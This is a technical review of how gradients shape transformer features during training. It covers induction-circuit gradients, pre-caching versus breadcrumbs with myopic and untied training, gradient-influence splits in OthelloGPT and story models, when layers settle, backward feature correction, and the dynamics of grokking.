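The gradient that passes back through a later head to a source position updates every earlier component that wrote to the residual stream there. These components include MLP neurons, and changes in them can in turn change the head they feed. The gradient also depends on the head's own weights. If $W_V$ and $W_K$ are near zero, almost no gradient reaches the source position through the head, even if the source holds information the head could use.

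In the induction circuit, the previous-token head feeds the induction head's keys, so the key path is the one that matters. Recall the term $e_A^\top M P\, e_A$ in the attention score from the second A to B, where $P$ is the previous-token head's copying matrix and $M$ the induction head's matching matrix. If the previous-token head attends only to A, the resulting update to $P$ is proportional to

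$$\alpha\,\big[\,g \cdot (o - v_B)\,\big]\; M^\top e_A\, e_A^\top ,$$

where $\alpha$, $g$ and $o$ belong to the induction head at the second A. Summed over many different tokens with roughly unrelated embeddings, these updates push $P$ towards $M^\top$. A previous-token head might at first write the preceding token in whatever form helps with next-token prediction. The update makes it write the token in the form that the induction head matches.

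This is the term $d\,c$ from the crude model at the start. It requires that $M$ is not zero, that the head already puts some attention on B, and that copying B's value helps more than copying the average value. The last condition is less demanding than it sounds, because a head can start to learn useful output weights while its attention is still uniform.

### From uniform to sharp attention

Suppose the attention head can attend to 256 positions. With uniform attention, each source has weight 1/256. If the head later puts 0.9 of its attention on one source, the value-path signal to that source is about 230 times larger for the same $g_i$.

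The key-path signal is instead proportional to $\alpha_{ij}(1-\alpha_{ij})$, because $v_j - o_i = (1-\alpha_{ij})(v_j - \bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the average value of the other 255 sources.

| Attention on the source | Value-path signal relative to uniform | Key-path signal relative to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 230 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 253 | 2.5 |

The table holds $g_i$, the query and the difference $v_j - \bar v$ fixed. The gradient through the key is largest when the head splits its attention evenly between this source and the rest. It shrinks as attention concentrates on this source, because a source that already gets nearly all the attention can't get much more. A previous-token head that feeds an induction head's keys should therefore receive the largest gradient through them while the induction head is partly formed.

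These numbers are for one reader, but a source usually has many, and their signals can add up. If 100 later positions each attend to it with weight 1/256 and their error signals all point in the same direction, the value-path total is 0.39 times one reader's $g$. If the directions are unrelated, the total is only about 0.04 times $g$. Uniform attention also gives all 256 sources the same value-path signal from a given reader, whether or not they hold anything useful, while sharp attention concentrates it on the source the reader uses.

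### Feedback, and why it stops

Agarwal and colleagues describe the feedback loop that follows from the two formulas. If a source's value helps a reader more than the average does, the reader's attention to that source grows. The reader's error signal then counts for more in the update to the value. This moves the value further in the helpful direction, and attention grows again. When one reader dominates a source, a step on the value lowers that reader's loss in proportion to $\alpha^2$. Raising $\alpha$ from 1/256 to 0.9 therefore makes a step of the same size reduce the loss about 53,000 times as much.

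A small calculation shows how abrupt this can be. Let $v$ be how far one source's value points in the helpful direction, starting at zero, and keep the values and scores of the other 255 sources at zero. Treat the score $s$ as a free parameter and hold the reader's error at 1. Then

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \alpha, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,v, \qquad \alpha = \frac{e^s}{e^s + 255} .$$

Integrating these equations shows that attention takes about 245 time units to double from 1/256 to 1/128, another 80 to reach one half, and only 3 more to reach 0.9. So a single head reading a fixed input can plateau and then rise suddenly even if no upstream part changes.

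The error would not stay at 1 during training. If we ignore later layers, $g_i = W_O^\top W_U^\top (p_i - y_i)$, where $p_i - y_i$ is the prediction error from the previous section. The entry for the correct token is −0.99 when the model gives that token a probability of 0.01, and −0.01 when the model gives it 0.99. As the prediction improves, $g_i$ approaches zero, and so do all the gradients that pass back through the head.

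Multiplying the attention on a source token by the error (one minus the probability of the right token) roughly estimates the gradient that reaches earlier layers through the head. At the start of training, with attention 1/256 and a probability of 0.01, the product is 0.004. Halfway through, with attention 0.5 and a probability of 0.3, it is 0.35. At the end, with attention 0.9 and a probability of 0.99, it is 0.009. The product rises about ninetyfold and then falls most of the way back, even though the head ends up depending almost entirely on this source. A small gradient at the last checkpoint therefore doesn't mean that the gradient through the head was small throughout training.

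One path can fade before the other. Once the sources that a head attends to are equally helpful, the scores stop changing, but the values keep changing while any error remains. Agarwal and colleagues connect this to their experiments on small models trained to do Bayesian inference, where attention patterns settled early while the value vectors kept lining up along a curve and the models' calibration kept improving. An earlier part of the network that feeds a head's values could keep changing long after the head's attention pattern appears to have settled.

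They also trained a single head to predict an eight-symbol Markov chain. With a learning rate ten times higher for the value weights than for the rest, the head reached the final loss of ordinary training in about 430 steps instead of 1,000, averaged over five runs. That fits the idea that slow-moving values delay the loop. But they didn't compare it with a run in which every learning rate was ten times higher, so some of the gain may not be specific to the values. Their derivations and simulations also cover a single head with no residual stream, so they include nothing upstream for the head to reshape.

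*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) simplifies the head further, to a value matrix and a single vector of scores. Training in this setting favours attention that concentrates on few positions. In a head with queries and keys, this concentration also depends on whether the outputs of earlier layers distinguish one position from another.

### Features computed for later use

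How much trained models rely on the signal that comes back through attention depends on why a vector at one position helps later predictions. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two possible reasons. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at a position because it will be useful at later positions, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

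To separate the two, they wrote the loss as if each position had its own copy of the weights, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$. The full gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j ,$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$. The terms with $j = i$ train each position for its own prediction, and the terms with $j > i$ train it for later ones. Myopic training drops the terms with $j > i$. The forward pass doesn't change, so later positions can still attend to earlier ones and use whatever they find. Wu and colleagues call the resulting rise in loss the myopia gap and use it to measure how much pre-caching matters.

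The first experiment used a synthetic task that requires a model to compute information at one position for use at later ones. The inputs $x_n$ are random numbers. With probability $p$, the correct output at position $n$ is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten inputs, and otherwise it is $x_n$. The efficient solution is to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position in the first layer, although position $n$ itself doesn't need it, and add up the results in the second layer. A two-layer transformer with ordinary training learned this solution, and linear probes recovered the sine from its first layer. Its normalised loss was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on $p$. Myopic models scored between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. The ordinary model succeeded even at $p = 0.01$, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use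 a given sine.

In real text, they found much less of this. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28 and myopic training reached 3.40, while a model with the same architecture that couldn't read earlier positions reached 5.33. Blocking every later-position term removed about 6% of what the model gained from context, and breadcrumbs were enough to produce the rest.

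Preparing for later positions also barely hurt the ordinary model's predictions at the current one. Wu and colleagues trained another network that took its past states from the finished ordinary model and only had to predict the next token. Its loss was just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

The gap grew with size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But these runs fine-tuned already trained models with or without the later-position terms, so they may show how well a model adapts to losing a signal it had relied on rather than how much it needed that signal during its original training.

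A multiplication task illustrates where pre-caching can happen. Wu and colleagues padded the numbers with extra zeros, which are trivial to predict and so leave the model free to do other work at those positions. Longer padding made the ordinary model more accurate, but it reduced the myopic model's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%.

If a position has to serve both its own prediction and later ones, the two signals may push the same vector in different directions. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* tests this by inserting an extra step after every token. The original step stores information for later positions, while the extra step makes the prediction and then stays visible for only 64 positions. This lowered the validation loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. A control with the same extra step but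 no separation of roles lowered it by 0.021 and 0.048. Separation itself therefore seems to account for about 0.02 of the reduction at either size, and most of the reduction in the larger model came from the extra computation. The main comparisons use one run each, though three runs at a smaller scale agreed.

The paper also measured the gradient from losses up to 512 positions ahead, relative to the gradient from the immediate prediction. At every distance, this relative gradient was higher at the storing steps than at positions in a standard transformer, and lower at the predicting steps.

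### Splitting the gradient in three

The myopia gap is a single number for a whole model. To ask what built one particular feature, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the gradient around a single vector, the residual stream $r_i^k$ at layer $k$ and position $i$. They use a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass but lets no gradient through it in the backward pass. Let $L_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and $L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ the same loss with a stop-gradient on $r_i^k$. The three components are

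$$\text{direct} = \nabla_\theta L_i - \nabla_\theta L_i^{\mathrm{sg}},$$

$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j \ne i} \big(\nabla_\theta L_j - \nabla_\theta L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\big),$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_j \nabla_\theta L_j^{\mathrm{sg}} .$$

Each subtraction leaves only the gradient that passes through $r_i^k$. Only attention can connect that vector to a later loss, so the pre-cached component includes the value-path and key-path signals from every downstream head that reads it, including signals that pass through several heads. The shared component does not pass through $r_i^k$, but it changes the weights that compute $r_i^k$. Adding the three lines cancels the stop-gradient terms and leaves the full gradient.

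The split between direct and shared gradient depends on which vector we choose. The same update to a previous-token head can be direct for the vector at "York" and shared for the vector at "vath".

To credit each component with building a feature, Rofin and colleagues train a model to the end and fit a linear probe, whose direction $w$ in the stream represents the feature. Then they train the model again from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. At each step, they compute the mismatch between the current weights $\theta$ and the final ones $\theta^*$,

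$$R = \tfrac12\big(\langle w, r_\theta\rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*}\rangle\big)^2 ,$$

which is half the squared difference between the feature's current and final values on the same input. The influence of a gradient component $G$ is $\langle \nabla_\theta R,\, G\rangle$. It is positive when a training step against $G$ brings the feature closer to its final value, and negative when the step moves it away. For plain gradient descent with small steps, the influences of the three components, summed over training and multiplied by the learning rate, add up to roughly the initial mismatch. For Adam, they keep a separate momentum for each component and apply the same scaling to all three.

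This accounting is clever, but it measures only progress towards the final direction. If the direct gradient first builds a feature at 60 degrees to its final direction, each unit of that early growth counts as only half a unit along $w$. If the early version is at a right angle to the final one, its growth counts as zero, even if a downstream head could never have formed without it.

### When one kind of gradient is missing

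Rofin and colleagues also trained models with gradient components removed. Myopic training blocks the pre-cached gradient. Untied training removes sharing by using one set of weights for positions up to a chosen point and another set for positions after it. With both restrictions, the weights for the early positions learn nothing from the later ones.

They tried the four combinations on two toy tasks, with ten runs each. Each sequence has ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then ten output tokens. In Majority, each output is the most frequent token so far, which a single attention layer can find by averaging. In Conditioned Majority, each output is the token that most often followed "A" in the random part. This takes something like an induction circuit, in which the first layer records which token came before each position and the second layer attends to the positions after an "A".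 The accuracies on the first output token were as follows.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Untied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic and untied | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Only Conditioned Majority needs the pre-cached gradient. The myopic models learned a partial solution but not the two-layer circuit. Untying the weights did not change accuracy on either task when the pre-cached gradient was present.

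The first ten tokens in this task are random, so recording the previous token in the first layer doesn't help to predict the next one, and $a$ is zero. In natural text the previous token does help, so a previous-token head in a language model could still form without pre-cached gradient.

On the same task, the influence measure showed that pre-cached influence built the previous-token feature in the untied models, as expected, but no component stood out in the ordinary models. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary models learned a less robust shortcut through shared gradient from the output positions. If so, the clearest evidence for a pre-cached feature comes from untied models, which nobody would train in practice.

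*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) stops gradients between blocks of layers and trains each block on its own loss, using its own small prediction network. Myopic training still lets a later layer shape an earlier one at the same position, but in greedy local learning no gradient crosses a block boundary at any position. A previous-token head would therefore have to form without any help from an induction head in a later block.

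### Useful and useless squares in Othello

OthelloGPT is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. Earlier studies had recovered the board state from the activations of such models but found the representation fragile. Rofin and colleagues used OthelloGPT to compare features that are needed for the next prediction with features that aren't. They call an occupied square useful if changing the colour of its piece would change which moves are legal next, and useless otherwise.

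They trained a six-layer model on about five million random games and computed influences for the 16 central squares at every fourth move. Probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones in every layer, and the gap widened with depth. The 95% confidence intervals for the summed influence of each component were:

| Component | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
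| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct gradient helps to build the representation of useful squares and has no clear effect on useless ones. The model learns useless squares anyway because the pre-cached and shared components are positive for them. For useless squares, the midpoint of the shared interval is more than three times that of the pre-cached interval, so most of what the model represents about them seems to be a by-product of weights it learned for other squares and positions. Pre-caching has a real but small effect here, and its interval for useful squares includes zero.

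All of these numbers come from one training run, so the intervals don't show how much the result would vary with different starting weights. A myopic version trained less stably, never matched the ordinary model and represented the board much worse. A small pre-cached component could still explain these differences, because a component can make a small measured contribution and still be necessary.

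### Stories and code

For natural text, Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on 64-token excerpts from simple children's stories, with ten runs for each type of training. They tracked 20 syntactic features, such as whether a token belongs to a noun, and one positional feature, which was how far through the full story the token appeared.

Myopic models had a much higher loss than ordinary models (3.29 compared with 2.53), but probes recovered syntactic features about equally well from both. Direct influence on these features was larger than pre-cached influence in every layer, whereas for the positional feature, pre-cached influence was larger in the second and third layers. The features the model needed for its next prediction mostly developed through training on that prediction, and pre-caching mattered for something more like the overall structure of a story.

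The gap of 0.76 is more than six times the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. The two studies used different data and models, and they may also have applied the stop-gradient differently. Wu and colleagues place it before the key and value matrices, so a head can still learn how to read earlier positions. Rofin and colleagues describe placing it after them. Taken literally, this means that a head's key and value weights learn only from its attention to its own position. Part of the larger gap could then come from heads that read earlier positions badly, rather than from missing upstream features.

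Retraining a large model twice to compute influences would cost far too much, so for Gemma 2, a language model from Google with two billion parameters, they used a substitute. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separately active directions, and switched off one feature at a time at one position. For each feature they computed

$$Q = \frac{\text{total change in predictions at later positions}}{\text{change in the immediate next prediction}} ,$$

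with changes measured by the KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. Under simplifying assumptions, $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the end of training.

Among 14,565 features, those with the highest $Q$ were mostly for code, including one for class and method definitions that scored above 13,000. But many of the features with the lowest $Q$ were also for code, including one for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages, which scored 0.002. $Q$ varied more in both directions for features related to code, mathematics or text structure than for the rest.

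They then tested whether future tokens are predictable from a model's present state because of its high-$Q$ features. They trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead and found that it relied less on features with high $Q$ than on features with low $Q$. For this kind of look-ahead, that supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis that later tokens are partly predictable because similar features help at neighbouring positions, without the model having to prepare for them. However, $Q$ describes what a feature does in the finished model, and a feature that now mainly serves later positions may have started out helping to predict the next token.

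### Does a large pre-cached share mean the upstream part came first?

A later attention head doesn't change what earlier layers learn, and the two-factor model shows why. Let $a$ again be the strength of the upstream part and $b$ that of the downstream part. The gradient on $a$ that comes through $b$ is the pre-cached gradient of $a$. We can add up how much of the growth in $a$ came from this gradient by the time the product $ab$ reaches one half.

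| Run | Which part is first | Pre-cached share of the growth in $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only $ab$ counts, $b$ held at 1 | downstream | 100% |
| Only $ab$ counts, both start at 0.01 | neither | 100% |
| $a$ is also useful alone, both start at 0.01 | upstream | about 25% |

Pre-cached gradient requires a downstream part that already reads the source, but the source doesn't need to contain anything useful yet. If a head happens to read a direction before any upstream layer writes to it, pre-cached gradient can build the upstream feature from scratch. In this model, the staged run has the smallest pre-cached share of the three runs, because the direct gradient had built most of the feature before the downstream part was strong enough to contribute.

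A large share credited to pre-caching isn't evidence against staging either. When features are vectors rather than single numbers, a feature may start in one direction because of the direct gradient and then turn a long way towards the direction that a downstream head reads. The influence measure would credit most of the final feature to pre-caching, even though the upstream part formed first and the head may have depended on its early form.

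The order in which the components act is more informative than their totals. Staging predicts that direct or shared gradient acts on a feature first and pre-cached gradient takes over later. Rofin and colleagues plot influence over training for only one feature, the positional one in the story models. Pre-cached influence on that feature begins partway through training, which they take as a hint that a circuit involving it was forming. They don't identify the circuit or say when the heads that read the feature appeared.

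Wu and colleagues measured the two kinds of gradient at saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M. Throughout training, the gradient from each position's own prediction was larger than the gradient from later positions' predictions, so pre-caching never dominated in the model as a whole. But this comparison covers all the weights together, and an induction circuit involves only a few heads. The gradient from later positions could dominate in those heads for thousands of steps without changing which total is larger.

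## Do earlier layers settle first, or are they rebuilt later?

A later head can reshape an earlier part only if that part is still changing when the head forms. If lower layers settle well before higher ones, there is little time for the reshaping described in the staged account. Researchers have measured this more for whole layers than for single heads, and their answers depend a good deal on how they define "settled".

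### Measuring when a layer has settled

The best-known evidence that lower layers finish first comes from image networks. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) compared every layer at many points in training with the layers of the finished network. Two layers can hold the same information but spread it over their neurons differently, so comparing them neuron by neuron would miss the similarity. Raghu and colleagues therefore recorded each neuron's outputs on a fixed set of inputs and treated a layer as the space that its neurons' lists of outputs span.

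1. Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which each layer's outputs vary most. The method keeps enough of them to explain 99% of the variance and drops the rest as mostly noise.
2. Canonical correlation analysis looks for pairs of linear combinations, one from each layer, that correlate as strongly as possible.
3. The similarity of the two layers is the average of these correlations,

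$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{\min(m_1, m_2)} \sum_i \rho_i ,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of directions kept. A value of 1 means that a linear map turns one layer's main directions into the other's.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the layers of a convolutional network and a residual network settled broadly from the bottom up, "with the exception of the very top layers". Recurrent networks behaved similarly. Raghu and colleagues used this pattern to design a training method called Freeze Training. In the convolutional network, they stopped updating layer $k$ of $n$ after a fraction $k/n$ of training, so in a ten-layer network the first layer would stop changing after 10% of training and the fifth after half. This saved computation and, over ten runs, seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

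Part of the bottom-up order comes from the comparison itself. A layer's output depends on all the weights below it, so if layer 1 drifts, the output of layer 5 drifts too unless the layers in between compensate. A higher layer will therefore rarely look settled before a lower one. The exception at the top may occur because the labels determine what the output should be, so any two accurate networks have similar outputs.

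Freeze Training is a more direct test, but it doesn't show that lower layers can learn without the higher ones. All the layers train together until the first freeze, so by then the lower layers have already received gradients through the layers above.

### Later measurements in transformers

In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) developed another way to compare layers, designed for language models. Their method describes a layer with a dictionary of example activations, each labelled with the prompt and token that produced it. It adds an activation whenever the existing entries reconstruct it badly. Two versions of a layer are similar if their dictionaries share many labels.

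They report reproducing Raghu and colleagues' layer-freezing results with this measure, so those results don't seem to depend on one particular way of comparing layers.

*Layer by Layer* (2025) examines Pythia models at several checkpoints. The earliest layers hardly changed after the initial phase of training, and the middle layers changed most. The paper's measures include how spread out a prompt's token vectors are and how sharply their path bends from one token to the next. A layer could replace much of its content without changing these summary measures. The dictionary comparison is better evidence of whether a layer has reached its final form, because it depends on how the layer represents particular tokens.

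Other recent measurements show when layers start to specialise, but no clear progression from earlier to later layers. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracks the query, key, value and output matrices of a 12-layer transformer. The matrices' magnitudes were nearly identical across layers before step 4,000 and began to diverge between steps 4,000 and 6,000. Updates to the matrices grew as the layers specialised, then shrank late in training.

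*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) reports that its main measures changed in a consistent direction at every sampled layer of each Pythia model, not only in the late layers. In EuroBERT-210M, a text encoder, two of these measures changed in the opposite direction at every sampled layer.

### A depth profile that forms early and keeps spreading

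Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, followed one property of attention through a whole training run. Let $Z_{ij}$ be the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, before the softmax and before the model hides later positions. It splits into two parts:

$$Z_{ij} = \tfrac12\,(Z_{ij} + Z_{ji}) \;+\; \tfrac12\,(Z_{ij} - Z_{ji}) .$$

The first part is the same in both directions and measures how relevant the two tokens are to each other. The second part, called routing, measures how much more one token attends to the other than vice versa. Its effective rank, the sum of its singular values divided by the largest, summarises its complexity. These singular values come in equal pairs, so an effective rank of 2 corresponds to a single pattern of sources and destinations.

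Their largest model had 355 million parameters and 24 layers, and trained for 28,000 steps. At step 1,000, the first layer's effective rank was about 100 because its weights were still close to random. By step 4,000, it had fallen to 4.58, while the last layer's rank had reached about 20, where it stayed. The overall pattern of low ranks in early layers and high ranks in later ones was already in place, but the share of layers with a rank of 5 or less kept growing.

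| Training step | Layers with routing rank of 5 or less |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 58% |
| 20,000 | 75% |
| 23,000 | 92% |

In a 24-layer model, the low-rank region spread upwards, growing from 12 layers to 22. Even the first layer hadn't finished at step 4,000, since its rank later fell to 2.00. The layers didn't settle in strict bottom-up order, because the last layer reached its final rank before many of the middle layers did.

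Jamil and Kapadia modified the model's attention by keeping only the routing part of the scores and adding a damping term for each token. They also removed layer normalisation, which standard transformers use to keep activations at a steady scale. At 125 million parameters, this design had a perplexity of 37.4, compared with 27.9 for a standard transformer (lower is better). The standard model's routing rank peaked in the middle layers, and in Pythia-410M the rank fell with depth. The rise in rank with depth therefore belongs to the modified design, and its timing may not carry over to ordinary models. Rank also doesn't measure which positions a layer connects, so those connections could change while the layer stays at rank 2.

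### How a higher layer can correct a lower one

*Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) presents the main opposing theory. Allen-Zhu and Li accept that a higher layer builds on features that lower layers have already learned. But they argue that a lower layer trained without the higher ones learns slightly wrong features, because training pushes it to fit parts of the target that it can't represent. Once a higher layer fits those parts, training can correct the lower layer's features.

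Their example is a target with a large simple part and a small complicated part:

$$G = x_1^4 + x_2^4 + \gamma\big[(x_1^4 + x_3)^2 + (x_2^4 + x_4)^2\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is small. The network has two trainable layers. The lower one can produce polynomials of degree 4, and the upper one can square combinations of the lower one's outputs and the inputs. Ideally, the lower layer would learn $x_1^4$ and $x_2^4$, and the upper layer would use them to build the bracket.

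1. *The lower layer learns a rough feature.* By itself, it fits the whole target as well as it can with degree 4. The bracket is out of its reach, but it can reduce the loss a little by bending its features towards it. For some input distributions, it learns $(x_1^2 + \gamma x_3^2)^2$ and $(x_2^2 + \gamma x_4^2)^2$, which are off by about $\gamma$.
2. *The upper layer learns from the rough feature.* It builds the bracket out of inputs that are off by $\gamma$. Since the target multiplies the bracket by $\gamma$, the resulting error in the output is only about $\gamma^2$.
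3. *The lower layer loses most of its error.* With both layers training, the part of the target that pulled the lower layer off course has shrunk from $\gamma$ to $\gamma^2$. The lower layer moves to something like $(x_1^2 + \gamma^2 x_3^2)^2$.
4. *The cycle repeats.* The upper layer now has better inputs and fits the bracket more closely, which lets the lower layer improve again.

If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the error in the lower features falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in the first round, and further rounds can make it as small as we like. Widening the lower layer wouldn't reduce this error, because a wider layer that trains alone is still trained to fit the bracket.

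Width does solve another problem in the example. The lower layer could fit the large part of the target with the wrong pair of features, because

$$\tfrac15(x_1^2 + 2x_2^2)^2 + \tfrac15(2x_1^2 - x_2^2)^2 = x_1^4 + x_2^4 .$$

These two features work just as well for the lower layer's own task, but the upper layer can't build the bracket because it can't recover $x_1^4$ from them. As in the crude model at the start, what an upstream part computes for its own task has to overlap with what the downstream part needs. Allen-Zhu and Li give the lower layer more neurons than it needs, with random starting weights, so the neurons learn many different mixtures of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. Three or more mixtures are usually enough for the upper layer to recover what it needs.

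How the correction reaches the lower layer matters for the staged account. In these networks, the output is a weighted sum of all the layers, so each layer has a direct path to the loss, much as in a residual stream. Allen-Zhu and Li say that the lower features improve mainly because the higher layer's contribution is subtracted from what remains to be fitted. This changes the lower layer's error signal, and little of the correction needs to pass back through the higher layer's weights. They cite experiments in which residual networks performed comparably when the gradient through the hidden weights was blocked but the direct path was kept.

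The third claim of the staged account is about the gradient that passes back through the attention head that reads the upstream part. Backward feature correction shows that a later part can improve an earlier one without much of that gradient. For instance, a lower layer in a language model might first use some of its capacity to guess repeated words. Once an induction head predicts those words better, the errors on them shrink and the lower layer can use that capacity for something else, even if the induction head never reads that layer's output.

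### What they prove, and for which networks

The theorem covers networks with $L$ layers whose neurons square their inputs, trained on targets that a similar network generates. The inputs come from Gaussian distributions or certain mixtures of them. With $d$ inputs, a variant of stochastic gradient descent reaches any error $\varepsilon$ using a number of samples and steps polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$. Kernel methods, which fit weights on fixed features, need a number of samples that grows as a power of $d$, with an exponent at least proportional to $2^L$.

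A second theorem describes the correction. Let $\gamma_\ell$ be the weight of layer $\ell$ in the target. If the first $\ell$ layers together have reached error $\varepsilon$, then up to constants the mean squared error of the features in any layer $\ell' \le \ell$ is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\ell+1}^2 + \varepsilon^2}{\gamma_{\ell'}^2} .$$

The term $\gamma_{\ell+1}$ comes from the first layer that isn't training yet. Suppose three trainable layers have weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01. When only the first trains, the bound on the typical error of its features is about 0.1. Training the second as well lowers the bound to about 0.01, and training all three removes this term, leaving only $\varepsilon$.

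These results depend on strong assumptions. Each layer must contribute far less to the target than the one below it, which Allen-Zhu and Li call the information gap. They argue that image data has this property, because a shallow network classifies most of CIFAR-10 correctly and each further layer adds little. The depth $L$ must also grow more slowly than $\log\log d$, which is only about 2.6 when $d$ is a million.

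Their algorithm starts training each layer only after the loss has fallen below a set threshold. They therefore assume the bottom-up start and prove the later correction. They don't prove that training one layer at a time must fail on these targets, but they don't expect it to succeed.

### What layer-by-layer training loses

They tested the idea on ordinary image networks. In one experiment, they trained only the first layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, for 80 epochs, until its features stopped improving. When they trained all the layers together, the first layer's features improved again.

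In another, they trained networks layer by layer, freezing each layer before adding the next. With moderately wide networks, test accuracy stopped rising after about three layers. Adding the layers one at a time while the earlier ones kept training gave almost the same accuracy as training all the layers from the start. So the lost accuracy came from freezing the lower layers, not from adding the higher ones late.

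The most detailed comparison used a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes. Researchers trained the first $\ell$ layers alone, then froze some or all of them and trained the rest of the network. The accuracies below are for single models.

| Training after the first $\ell$ layers | $\ell = 3$ | $\ell = 9$ | $\ell = 21$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further layers | 41.1% | 67.3% | 76.9% |
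| Freeze all $\ell$, train the rest | 72.9% | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Freeze all but the last 2 of the $\ell$ | 79.6% | 72.3% | 75.8% |
| Freeze all but the last 8 of the $\ell$ | – | 79.9% | 77.6% |
| Train all layers together | 79.9% | 79.3% | 79.1% |

Freezing the first nine layers lowered performance by 9.5 percentage points, and letting eight of the nine change again reversed the whole drop. Freezing only the first layer lowered performance by 0.3 points, so the lowest layer needed hardly any correction, which agrees with the early settling that Raghu and colleagues observed. The layers somewhat above it did need correction. With 21 layers trained alone, releasing eight of them still left the network 1.5 points behind.

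The corrections to the weights themselves were small. Allen-Zhu and Li compared each neuron's weights after training the first $\ell$ layers alone with its weights after training the whole network. For every $\ell$ they tested, the average cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97. For $\ell = 9$ it was 0.965, or an angle of about 15 degrees.

### Why the output layer may have to learn first

Lower layers can learn early only if the gradient that reaches them is informative. Tian (2025) examines when it becomes informative in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. In grokking, a network fits its training examples long before it becomes accurate on new ones.

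Take a network with one hidden layer. Let $F$ hold the hidden activations for all training examples, $V$ the output weights and $Y$ the labels, with a 1 in each row for the correct class. Leaving out a step that centres the data, the downhill push on the hidden activations is

$$G = (Y - FV)\,V^\top .$$

At the start, $V$ is small and random, so $G$ is small and depends little on which features would be useful. Tian calls $G$ pure noise, which slightly overstates the point, because even random output weights give each label its own direction.

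The output weights can learn at once, however. While $V$ is small, it changes at a rate of about $F^\top Y$, so after a time $t$ it is roughly $t\,F^\top Y$. Substituting this into the formula for $G$ gives

$$G \approx t\;YY^\top F .$$

An entry of $YY^\top$ is 1 if two examples have the same label and 0 otherwise. The push on a hidden neuron's activation for one example is therefore proportional to the sum of its activations on all examples with the same label. After centring, if a neuron happens to respond slightly more to one label than to others, training strengthens the difference. The output layer has to learn to use the random features before training can improve them.

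Tian divides training into three stages. First, the output layer fits the training data using nearly random features, in effect memorising it. Each hidden neuron then learns a feature independently. Later, the neurons start to interact, so that similar ones become less alike and the gradient shifts towards features that the network still lacks.

The experiments fit this order. Networks were trained to add numbers modulo 71 on 2,016 of the 5,041 possible pairs, with results averaged over 15 runs. The output weights changed a lot first, and the hidden weights followed. The networks went on to generalise only with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. Weight decay stops the output layer from fitting the labels perfectly, and the remaining error keeps some gradient flowing to the hidden layer.

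Tian also started the output weights at exactly zero, which removes the random part of the first gradient. The hidden layer then learned faster, ten times faster in some deeper networks.

Tian argues that in networks with many layers, label information passes back to every hidden layer once the output layer has learned. Only the lowest layer also receives meaningful input, because the layers above it receive random transformations of the data. Learning should therefore start at the lowest layer and move up, with each layer starting to learn only after the one below has learned something useful.

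Tian sketches this part of the argument without proving it, and one step is doubtful. The output layer learns from random features in the first stage, so it isn't clear why a middle layer couldn't do the same. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries the token embeddings to every layer, so higher layers have meaningful input even before the lower layers learn. Tian leaves the analysis of how higher layers later adjust the lower ones for future work.

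### How a layer can look finished and still need correction

A layer can settle early and still be corrected later if the correction is small compared with what the layer has already learned. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example, the rough version of $x_1^2$ is $x_1^2 + 0.1\,x_3^2$ when $\gamma$ is 0.1. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the rough version has a correlation of 0.995 with the exact one, and the first round of correction raises this to 0.99995. A plot of similarity over time would look flat from the start, even though the error in the feature fell tenfold.

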